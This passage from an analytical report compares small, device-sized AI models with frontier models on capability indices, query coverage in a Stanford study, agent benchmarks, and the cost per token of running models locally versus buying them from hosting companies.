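The estimate has held up in 2026. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a Capabilities Index score of 144 for the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February. It lists the same score for an open-weight model that Google released in April, when Gemma 4 came out. The frontier reached about 144 at the end of March 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the lags are about 11 and 12 months by the strict rule.

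The small models looked better on another index. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning and Gemma 4 31B matched it at low reasoning. Gemma 4 came out eight months after GPT-5. OpenAI's own small open model, gpt-oss-20b, came out the same week as GPT-5 and scored about 24 on this index, against 42 for Qwen and 39 for Gemma.

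Models with equal totals had different strengths. The two small models beat GPT-5 on some agent tests, and Gemma solved 36 per cent of a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5 at its low setting. The small models did much worse on a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, where Qwen scored −42 and Gemma −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. A larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. A model has to store facts in its weights, and Artificial Analysis doubts that longer reasoning can make up for having fewer weights.

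### Small models beside Claude Fable 5.2

Artificial Analysis now scores device-sized models on the same Progress Index that Raschka used for frontier models. The small-model scores in the table come from the German edition of its list, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, as of early December.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
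| Claude Fable 5.2 | hosted only | – | 368 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | data-centre size | – | 337 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 550 GB | 323 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 17.5 GB | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion (5.4 billion) | 13 GB | 300 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion (2.8 billion) | 7.5 GB | 264 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion (dense) | 3.5 GB | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion (dense) | 15 GB | 253 |

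Ergo scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. The best device-sized models score 300, which the frontier passed earlier still, so they lag by more than six months. The lag is longer for a 16-gigabyte laptop, which can hold MiniCPM5 or K2 Horizon.

Models running on a device trail the best by more than the table implies. Artificial Analysis tests models through hosting companies, while a laptop owner runs a 4-bit copy, and in the Stanford tests going from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Scores also depend on how long the model reasons. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave Qwen3.8 27B a score of 303 at its highest reasoning setting, 283 at its lowest and 262 with reasoning off. The highest setting is the least practical on a slow machine. According to Artificial Analysis'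 *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model takes about 29 minutes per task on the firm's main index when a data centre generates 64 tokens a second, and it reads about 77 tokens for each one it writes. An M4 Max could write at most about 40 tokens a second with this model and would read far more slowly than a data centre.

Third, scores on the index shift between lists. K2 Horizon 7B fell from 263 to 256 between the November and December lists, and Nanbeige4.3-33B, another small model, fell from 306 to 299. Differences of five or ten points therefore mean little.

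Artificial Analysis' main index has changed more drastically. In August, Simon Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) called the small Qwen "truly astonishing" for coming within a point of GLM-5.2, which is nearly 28 times its size. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests, and the same model now scores 20. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new tests, which include business projects spread over several weeks in which an agent may take up to 500 turns per task. The two scores can't be compared, but 20 is still above the median of 11 for open models of this size. In September, Mozilla estimated that the best model that runs on one GPU was 23 points below the top of the older index. That seems inconsistent with Willison's figure, probably because Mozilla's estimate was based on small models from the spring.

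### What closes the gap

Most of the progress came from better models rather than better hardware. Gaming cards gained memory between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, but laptops did not see the same change. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that a top MacBook Pro could run between May 2024 and May 2026, and finds that the machine's memory limit stayed at 128 gigabytes. Its bandwidth grew by about 50 per cent, which affects only speed.

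Part of the improvement comes from more efficient algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year. This helps small developers, who could not keep up if progress came mainly from ever larger training runs.

Cheaper training does not by itself make a model smaller. But a study of 51 open models on five benchmarks, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months, a roughly elevenfold reduction each year. The study calls this the "densing law". One pair in the table above fits it. K2 Horizon 7B slightly outscores Gemma 4 31B with 4.4 times fewer parameters, and the law would predict a factor of about 4.5 for the time between them, which is less than eight months. One pair picked with hindsight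 proves little, and the study tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants or agents.

Much of the recent gain comes from that later stage, known as post-training, in which developers train a finished base model on worked solutions and reward it for correct results. In distillation, one form of post-training, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. For example, Epoch AI's data show that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released a version of it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1, which scored 62 per cent with the same number of parameters.

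R1 was an open model, so distilling from models like it requires only that companies keep publishing large ones. Distillation from closed models is easier to disrupt. *Local AI comes from China and fits on a consumer GPU* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of sending Claude nearly 29 million queries through 25,000 fake accounts to train Qwen. Anthropic says on its site that Chinese laboratories are close behind the leaders because of large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter rules, so it has reason to emphasise copying over their own research. But if it is even partly right, better detection of fake accounts would slow the progress of small models.

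Frontier companies also reveal a good deal by selling their products. Cloutier and colleagues describe other laboratories identifying the key advance behind each new model, reverse-engineering it and closing the gap, with distillation speeding this up. Secrecy delays this but has not so far prevented it. Published research also helps, though less than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe needed to repeat the training.

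A model that copies another can beat it on individual benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of tests, although they still prefer Fable for their daily work. According to the blog post about Qwen, a copy cannot surpass the original, and this is more accurate for the frontier as a whole. Without closed models to imitate, open developers would keep their own gains from post-training and denser designs, but they would have to make the next big discovery themselves.

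### Two forecasts

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineers' conference, Ahmad Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, by late 2027. He meant a new, smaller model, since GLM-5.2 itself would never fit. His company, Osmantic, helps people and businesses run AI on their own hardware. The prediction rests on the densing law. Shrinking 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that Epoch AI allows for this card takes 4.2 halvings, or 15 months, and reaching a more comfortable 27 billion takes 17 months.

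By one measure, Osman's forecast came true more than a year early, when Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August. But in forecasting a "GLM-5.2-class" model, Osman assumes that equal benchmark scores mean equal ability. He cites Qwen3.6-27B as beating a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, yet Alibaba's documentation shows the larger model ahead on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Device-sized models may already match GLM-5.2's coding scores, but they could still trail it in 2028 on recall of facts or reliability over long agent tasks.

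In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Saagar Pateder expects that by early 2029 a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run in 16 gigabytes of memory on a laptop costing about $1,000. He plotted scores on the fourth version of Artificial Analysis' index and extended separate trends for frontier models, open models (which he assumed to lag by about four months) and laptop-sized models. The forecast does not account for better laptops, and it covers only benchmarks. He thinks parity in real work would take another 6 to 12 months.

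A separate calculation gives a date close to his. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's level on the Progress Index with 1.1 trillion parameters on 1 December 2026. A 16-gigabyte laptop can hold about 14 billion, which is 79 times fewer. If the number of parameters needed to reach that level halves every three and a half months, it would fall to 14 billion in 22 months, in October 2028.

Both calculations depend most on the assumption that small models will keep improving at the recent rate for about two more years. That assumption is most likely to fail on factual knowledge. The test of factual recall counts for 15 per cent of the current index, and the April results suggest that smaller models recall fewer facts. Letting the model look facts up would help, but the index's knowledge tests may not allow it. Pateder's forecast also depends on new large open models continuing to appear, because small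 ones learn from them. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the version of the index he used, so his prediction will be hard to check against the original measure.

### A steady lag and a widening gap

Both forecasts predict when small models will reach a fixed level of ability. Small models could reach it on time and still fall further behind the best ones, because the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the best models improve faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

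Progress at the frontier may have sped up again. GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index with 159 points in the spring of 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. That is about 25 points a year, up from 14. A ten-month lag for device-sized models equalled about 12 points at the old pace and would equal about 21 at the new one. Globaia leaves open whether the November jump was a one-off.

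Users may not notice a measured gap between models. Pateder, who asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, did not find that Fable 5 answered his everyday questions better than earlier models.

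## Estimating how much work a local model can take over

Pateder's experience suggests that a local model could trail the frontier by a year and still answer most everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford study, is the largest attempt to measure how many. Its headline figure is 88.7 per cent, the share of queries in its sample that local models can answer correctly. In the same data, the best single model, which needs an expensive machine, correctly answers about 71 per cent, and a model that fits on an ordinary laptop about 60 per cent.

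### A million questions

Saad-Falcon and colleagues took their questions from four sets. Half a million came from WildChat, a collection of real prompts to ChatGPT, and another half million from NaturalReasoning, whose questions are mostly about science, computing and maths. The other two sets were exams, with 12,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. Every query was single-turn, with one question and one answer. The team removed duplicates, non-English chat prompts, and anything longer than 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens).

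A model counted as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token, whatever its total size. More than 20 models qualified, most of them from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families.

Three of the sets come with correct answers, but the chat prompts don't, so GPT-4o judged those replies. It compared each local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, the top open model on a public leaderboard in August 2025, and chose one of five verdicts, from significantly better to significantly worse. A win or a tie counted as a correct answer. For creative prompts and requests for advice, the judge also weighed qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. For technical prompts, it considered only correctness.

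The table shows the best single local model of each year. The power figures follow from dividing coverage by intelligence per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Hardware | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Queries answered correctly | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |
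| Intelligence per watt | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |

The increase measures progress against a fixed standard. Frontier models also improved over the same two years, so local models narrowed the gap by less than the table might suggest.

### What intelligence per watt measures

Intelligence per watt, the share of correct answers divided by average power draw, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit better models for a 3.1-fold gain in accuracy and better hardware for a 1.7-fold drop in power. The split is approximate because a chip's power draw also depends on the model it runs.

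Intelligence per watt leaves out time, so a chip that takes ten times as long to answer with the same accuracy and power gets the same score. In the study's phone test, the iPhone scored at least seven times as high as the M4 Max with the same small model, although it answered fewer questions correctly (38 per cent against 44.5) and took ten times as long. Dividing accuracy by energy instead of power accounts for time. On that measure, efficiency rose 18-fold, 3.1-fold from models and 5.9-fold from hardware, because newer chips also finish sooner.

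Neither ratio measures how much work a local model can take over, because a low-power chip can score well even if its model is wrong most of the time. Coverage is more useful for estimating this.

### Why 88.7 per cent is too high

A query counts towards the 88.7 per cent figure if any of the 20-odd local models got it right. To reach that figure in practice, a user would need all of those models installed and software that always sent each query to a model that would answer it correctly. Choosing the best model after seeing the answers inflates the result, most of all on multiple-choice exams. If 20 models each guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 per cent of the time. Real models do much better than chance and often make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller than in this example.

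On the three sets with known answers, the hosted models did not get the same help, and the study's figures for the best of three hosted models are identical to the scores of the single best one. That is why the local group appears to beat the frontier on all three sets, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this is a selection effect. Comparing one local model with one hosted model gives a different result.

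| Question set | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro, hosted | Any of the local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 88.9% | 89.5% | 97.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.4% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| NaturalReasoning | 64.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 51.5% | 66.5% | 77.0% |
| Average | 71.4% | 80.3% | 88.9% |

The best local model came within a point of Gemini on chat and trailed it by 13 to 15 points on the two harder reasoning sets. Gemini failed about a fifth of the queries, so 71 per cent is closer to frontier performance than it appears.

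The result for NaturalReasoning is uncertain because the paper's main text gives the local group's coverage as 88.3 per cent, but an appendix table gives 63.0 per cent. With the lower figure, the average across the four sets falls to about 83 per cent. When the team simulated routing between local and hosted models, it assumed local models could answer 80.7 per cent of queries, which is exactly the average of the appendix's figures for chat and NaturalReasoning.

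The chat results have a different problem. The judge, GPT-4o, rated gpt-oss-120b above GPT-5, which scored 81.9 per cent. Perhaps the prompts were easy enough for all the leading models to answer about equally well, or perhaps GPT-4o, which is older than the models it judged, could not distinguish their answers. The reference answers also came from an open model, so a tie shows that a local model matched Qwen3-235B, not necessarily the frontier. Elsewhere the paper gives the best local model's chat score as 78.2 per cent, so the local score here could be off by ten points.

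Hardware lowers the estimate again, because gpt-oss-120b in practice needs one of the 128-gigabyte machines. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, a good choice for a 32-gigabyte laptop, averaged 66.7 per cent. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, which fit comfortably on a 16-gigabyte laptop, averaged 60.0 and 57.5 per cent. Qwen3-4B, which is about the right size for a phone, averaged 49.6 per cent.

These are 2025 models. The small models of late 2026 are much stronger and would almost certainly cover more of the same questions at every model size.

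### Which questions local models get wrong

The table shows the share of queries in each subject that at least one local model answered correctly, according to the appendix. These shares have the same hindsight problem as the headline figure, so the differences between subjects are more informative than the shares themselves.

| Subject | Share of chat prompts | Chat, answered | Reasoning, answered |
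|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, design, sport, entertainment and media | 47.1% | 98.7% | 52.9% |
| Computing and maths | 18.1% | 99.5% | 67.3% |
| Life, physical and social science | 5.6% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Education | 4.6% | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Business and finance | 3.9% | 97.8% | 55.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.2% | 98.9% | 40.8% |
| All subjects | 100% | 98.4% | 63.0% |

Local models' coverage hardly varied by subject in chat, but in reasoning their coverage of engineering was half that of education. Nearly half of the chat prompts were about arts and entertainment, where a fluent reply is often enough, so local models would cover much less of a sample from an engineering firm.

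Saad-Falcon and colleagues also sorted the reasoning questions into five levels, by the size of model needed to solve them. Between 2023 and 2025, local models gained 24 to 54 percentage points on the three easiest levels and 24 on the fourth. On the hardest level they rose only from 3.3 to 4.7 per cent, partly because that level consists of questions that no model in the study could solve.

Small models also fail on questions that depend on stored knowledge. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tests models on riddles that require wide knowledge of the world's cultures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4 per cent of them, Gemma 4 31B solved 39.6 per cent, and no model with 8 billion parameters or fewer solved more than 10.4 per cent. Web search did not reliably help. The answer to one Kenyan riddle is the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, but several models answered with the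 railway itself.

The gap is much smaller when the answer is in a text the model can read. In *As We May Search* (2026), software on an M1 laptop found the five most relevant passages for each question, and the model answered from them. The best of four small local models included the correct answer in 56 per cent of its replies, within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini. The test scored only 147 questions, so 4 points is about six questions. GPT-4o-mini is also a small hosted model from 2024. Still, the result suggests local models suit questions about a user's own documents better than questions about the world.

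### Agent tasks

The million queries include no agent work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested that separately on a Mac Studio and a data-centre server, in a small test they call a "sanity check". It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and other tools, and 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest open model on both, completed 37.5 per cent of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7 per cent on the server. On GAIA it scored 14.2 on the Mac and 16.4 on the server. No frontier model took part, so the test shows only that an open model loses about two points when it runs on a Mac instead of the server.

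In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) compared local and hosted models on agent work. They ran both through OpenJarvis, their framework for personal assistants, on eight benchmarks with 508 tasks in total, and repeated each test five times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Qwen3.5-122B | Best local model | Best hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCall-15, calling tools | 15 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 53.3% |
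| PinchBench, everyday agent tasks | 23 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming puzzles | 100 | 78.6% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| τ-Bench V2, airline and retail service | 100 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom service | 40 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 100% |
| GAIA, general assistance | 50 | 55.0% | 55.7% | 62.0% |
| LiveResearchBench, research reports | 100 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| DeepResearchBench, research reports | 80 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
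| Average | | 80.3% | 83.3% | 86.5% |

The best local model matched or beat the best hosted one on four of the eight benchmarks. Qwen3.5-122B, the best single local model, averaged 80.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best single hosted model, averaged 83.5 per cent. Choosing the best hosted model for each benchmark, as the paper does for local models, raises the hosted average to 86.5 per cent.

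Three of the four results are weak evidence of parity. On ToolCall-15, Qwen3.5-122B led by the equivalent of one task in 15. All three hosted models scored 100 per cent on PinchBench, so a local model could at best tie, and the lead on τ-Bench V2 was less than a point. Gemma 4 26B clearly won on the fourth benchmark, LiveCodeBench, but it scored only 28 per cent on ToolCall-15. Qwen3.5-122B trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points on LiveCodeBench.

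The local models lost to hosted models on telecom support, GAIA and both research benchmarks. They trailed by 14 points on telecom support, where the agent must guide a customer through technical repairs, and by 15 on DeepResearchBench. The real gaps may be wider, because some hosted models scored unusually low, which the team attributes to incomplete tool connections in its own test software. GPT-5.4 looks like one such case, since it scored 33.3 per cent on GAIA while a local model with 9 billion parameters scored 35.0.

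Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's best model, and small models have also improved since the spring, so the gap today could be larger or smaller.

### What the agent results need in hardware

The team ran Qwen3.5-122B at 8 bits per weight, so its weights take up 122 gigabytes and almost fill a 128-gigabyte machine. A 4-bit copy would fit easily but probably score lower. The paper lists speeds of 45 tokens a second on a $3,499 Mac Studio and 20 on the DGX Spark. It also lists a prefill speed of about 10,000 tokens a second on the Spark. That is nearly nine times what a tester measured on the same machine with gpt-oss-120b, which uses half as many weights per token, so the listed waiting times are probably too short.

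Models that fit on cheaper machines score lower, but by less than the price difference suggests. Qwen3.5-35B, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, averaged 77.1 per cent at 16 bits, where it takes 70 gigabytes. The 4-bit copy that a 32-gigabyte laptop could hold would do somewhat worse. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 67.4 per cent, and the paper's speeds imply that it needs about eight and a half minutes to read 32,000 tokens and write 4,000 on a $999 Mac Mini.

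The software around the model also affects the result. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, scored 96.0 per cent on PinchBench with Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing Claude with Qwen3.5-9B and changing nothing else lowered the score to 62.3 per cent. The same small model scored 88.4 per cent in OpenJarvis, with prompts, tools and settings chosen for it. On GAIA, the same three set-ups scored 58.0, 19.2 and 41.5 per cent. A user who swaps a local model into an assistant designed for a hosted one will therefore underestimate what the local model can do. Having a hosted model tune the local set-up before use narrowed the gap further.

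### From requests to tokens and spending

Coverage counts requests, but programming requests are much longer than chats. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of models. Programming prompts average more than 20,000 tokens, according to the summary of the study on Empirical Economics of AI. That is over twice the length of the longest query the Stanford team kept, so the team's coverage figures do not apply to the average programming request on OpenRouter.

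Suppose users send 1,000 requests, of which 180 are for programming and 820 are chats, since 18 per cent of WildChat prompts were about computing and maths. Suppose also that each chat has 400 input tokens and 600 output tokens, and each programming request has 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. If a local model handles none of the programming and 88.9 per cent of the chats, as gpt-oss-120b did, it answers 729 of the 1,000 requests but processes only 16 per cent of the tokens (729,000 of 4.6 million).

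AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. If users would otherwise send their chats to Sonnet and their programming to Fable, a chat costs about 0.7 cents and a programming request 25 cents. The local model then saves about $5 of a $51 bill.

| Share of programming requests | Work the local model takes | Requests | Tokens | Hosted spending |
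|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 88.9% of chats | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| 5% | 88.9% of chats | 84% | 42% | 30% |
| 18% | 88.9% of chats and half the programming | 82% | 57% | 54% |

The example probably overstates how much programming ordinary chat users do, since their questions about code tend to be short, and understates it for professional developers. Anthropic discounts input that it has already processed and stored, charging $0.25 per million tokens. If 90 per cent of the programming input qualified, the local model's share of spending in the first row would rise from 10 to 26 per cent. Agents have the opposite effect, because OpenRouter logs each call to a model as a request, so one agent task of 50 rounds becomes 50 long requests.

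Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up about 18 per cent of the company's revenue in February 2026. Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts Claude Code's annual revenue rate at $2.5 billion by that month, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the whole company's at $14 billion. Coding's total share was higher, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their coding tools.

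### Whether demand follows the frontier

How much of this work moves to devices also depends on what people will ask for next. One view is that most questions are already easy enough for local models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which 77 per cent of ChatGPT queries asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Saad-Falcon and Narayan consider chat and simple retrieval "nearly saturated locally". The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, writing about the Stanford results, concludes that local models and a router are enough for "the supermajority of work". If they are right, each new generation of small models brings devices closer to doing everything that most people need.

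The opposing view is that people give better models harder work. On OpenRouter, reasoning models went from no usage to more than half of all tokens in about a year. Spending has grown fastest where the best models matter most. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $2.5 billion in the three months to February, and Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit Claude Code with putting the company ahead. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, although they could have chosen much cheaper open models.

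Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so a good deal of demand does not need frontier models. But this is not evidence of a move to devices, because DeepSeek accounted for 14.4 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens that the ten largest open-model developers served, and its main models are far too big for a laptop.

The share of models with fewer than 15 billion parameters fell over the same period. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla's AI blog, objects that developers design such models to run on users' hardware, where OpenRouter cannot count their use. The decline is therefore weak evidence against local use. Nobody has published comparable figures for tokens that people generate on their own machines.

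The growth figures are also flawed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, but this includes new customers as well as heavier use by existing ones. Token counts can also rise without any extra work. Since Claude 4.7, Anthropic's software has split the same text into about 30 per cent more tokens. Revenue growth doesn't show whether customers are doing harder tasks or more of the same tasks. Anthropic's customers also include many software companies, whose needs are not typical.

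Records of past questions have the opposite bias. People rarely ask a chatbot for things they expect it to get wrong, so the WildChat prompts, which date from 2024 or earlier, partly reflect the limits of models at that time. A local model's coverage of a fixed set of old questions can approach 100 per cent while people move on to tasks outside it.

The evidence so far supports each view on a different measure. Chat requests look close to saturated, while tokens and spending have followed frontier models into programming and agent work. In the worked example, raising programming's share of requests from 5 to 18 per cent cuts the local model's share of tokens from 42 to 16 per cent, although the model is no worse. For devices to process most tokens, local models would also have to take over a large part of the programming.

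## Comparing the cost of a token on a device and in a data centre

Even if a local model could take over half of the programming, the user would still have to buy a machine to run it, and a hosting company would usually sell the same open-weight model's tokens for less than the machine costs per token. A local machine can pay for itself if it replaces a frontier model for about half an hour of writing a day, but most of that saving comes from switching to a smaller model, which a data centre can also run.

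### The formula and a worked example

The cost of writing a token on a device has two parts, the hardware and the electricity:

cost per token = (hardware price ÷ tokens written in the machine's lifetime) + (power × electricity price ÷ speed)

A $4,000 machine that generates 40 tokens a second and lasts three years would generate about 3.8 billion tokens if it never stopped, so the hardware would cost $1.06 per million tokens. If the owner uses it for two hours a day, it generates a twelfth as many tokens and the hardware costs about $12.70 per million. Generating a million tokens takes just under seven hours, which adds about $0.12 for electricity at 100 watts and $0.17 per kilowatt-hour.

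| Use per day | Tokens written per day | Hardware, per million tokens | Hardware and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3.5 million | $1.06 | $1.18 |
| 8 hours | 1.2 million | $3.17 | $3.29 |
| 2 hours | 288,000 | $12.70 | $12.80 |
| 5 minutes | 12,000 | $304 | $304 |

The last row describes someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets 600-token answers. The machine costs $3.65 a day even if they ask nothing. The example assumes that the machine has no resale value after three years and uses no power while idle, and it leaves out the time the machine takes to read input.

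### What hosting companies charge

Hosting companies charge separately for input and output. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the August 2025 prices of several open-weight models on OpenRouter. Sagrista Selles's *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* gives the May 2026 price of a newer model from DeepSeek. Starry Hope's *GPT-5.4 Mini Pricing Changes the Math on Local AI Hardware* gives the output price of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, and its monthly estimates imply an input price of about $0.75. The Claude prices are from the previous section.

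| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | $0.03 | $0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.035 | $0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.10 | $0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.22 | $0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, May 2026 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | about $0.75 | $4.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

*The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models* (O'Claire, 2026) found that the frontier models of Anthropic and OpenAI cost nearly 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4. The gap is smaller for the largest open models. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model.

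Prices have mostly fallen. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. But on 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in the list price of an open model. The August 2025 prices above are therefore only a rough guide to late 2026.

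### How long a real machine must run

The GMKtec EVO-X2 is a mini PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip. The version with 128 GB of memory now costs $3,499.99, up from $1,999, according to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X2 Power Draw* (2026). ZyVOP's *Can a $2,000 Mini PC Replace Your AI Cloud Bill?* (2026) gives speeds for this class of machine of 53 to 56 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b and about 12 with the dense Qwen3.6-27B. Starry Hope's *Your Mini PC Costs $10 to $100 a Year to Run 24/7* (2026) reports that the EVO-X2 draws 147 to 180 watts under load and that American households paid an average of 18.56 cents per kilowatt-hour in March.

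With these figures, a machine that runs nonstop generates gpt-oss-120b tokens for $0.83 per million, of which $0.15 is electricity. At two hours a day, the cost is $8.23 per million. The table shows how many hours a day the machine would have to generate tokens, for three years, to match each hosted output price.

| Hosted model it replaces | Output price | $4,000 example machine | EVO-X2 with gpt-oss-120b |
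|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.60 | 53 hours a day | 36 hours a day |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.50 | 5.8 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $10 | 2.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | 31 minutes | 19 minutes |

Neither machine can break even against the same model in a data centre, because that would take 36 hours of use a day. At its old price of $1,999, before memory prices rose, the EVO-X2 could have broken even at just under 21 hours a day. Against Fable 5.1, it breaks even at 19 minutes a day, or about 64,000 output tokens. A person who asks 20 questions a day gets only 12,000, so even a frontier model would cost them less than the machine.

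The dense model does worse. At 12 tokens a second, the electricity alone costs about $0.71 per million tokens, while hosting companies charged $0.45 for the slightly larger Qwen3-32B. Generating tokens on this machine would therefore cost more than buying them from a host, even if the hardware were free.

Idle power raises the cost further. *The Economics of Owning Your Own Inference*, a post by the owner of two such machines, puts the idle draw of a Strix Halo computer at 35 watts. If the EVO-X2 stays on all day and works for two hours, idling adds about $0.36 per million tokens. The post also reports that an older server with NVIDIA P40 cards draws 340 watts at idle, which costs $462 a year in electricity.

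### Counting the tokens the machine reads

Output is the most expensive part of the work, but agents process far more input than they generate output. AMD's *Cloud AI Costs Are Growing* assumes that an office worker who regularly uses an agent needs 5.7 million input tokens and 574,000 output tokens a day. A DGX Spark running gpt-oss-120b at its measured speeds would take 1.4 hours to process the input and 3.9 hours to generate the output.

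| Source of the day's tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, hosted | $1.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b on a $4,699 DGX Spark, with electricity | $4.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $86 |

The Spark's figure assumes a draw of 100 watts. If Anthropic's discount on stored input applied to 90 per cent of the input, it would more than halve Fable's bill, but the Spark would still be much cheaper. The Spark would, however, cost more than three times as much as running the same model in a data centre.

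Local machines compete best on processing input. A Spark that did only this would cost about $0.04 per million tokens plus a little electricity, compared with the hosted price of $0.15. With AMD's mixture of input and output, the Spark could therefore break even against hosted gpt-oss-120b, but only if it worked more than 20 hours a day for three years. About four such workers would have to share it in shifts around the clock.

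### Other people's calculations

Owners and bloggers who compared the same model in both places mostly found the hosted version cheaper. *The Economics of Owning Your Own Inference* puts the full cost of an 8-billion-parameter model at $0.90 per million tokens on a $3,000 Strix Halo machine and $1.28 on the P40 server, both higher than every hosted price for that model. The Strix Halo figure is too low under the post's own assumption that the machine's cost is spread over two years. That comes to $0.17 an hour, but the calculation uses $0.11, the hourly cost over three years.

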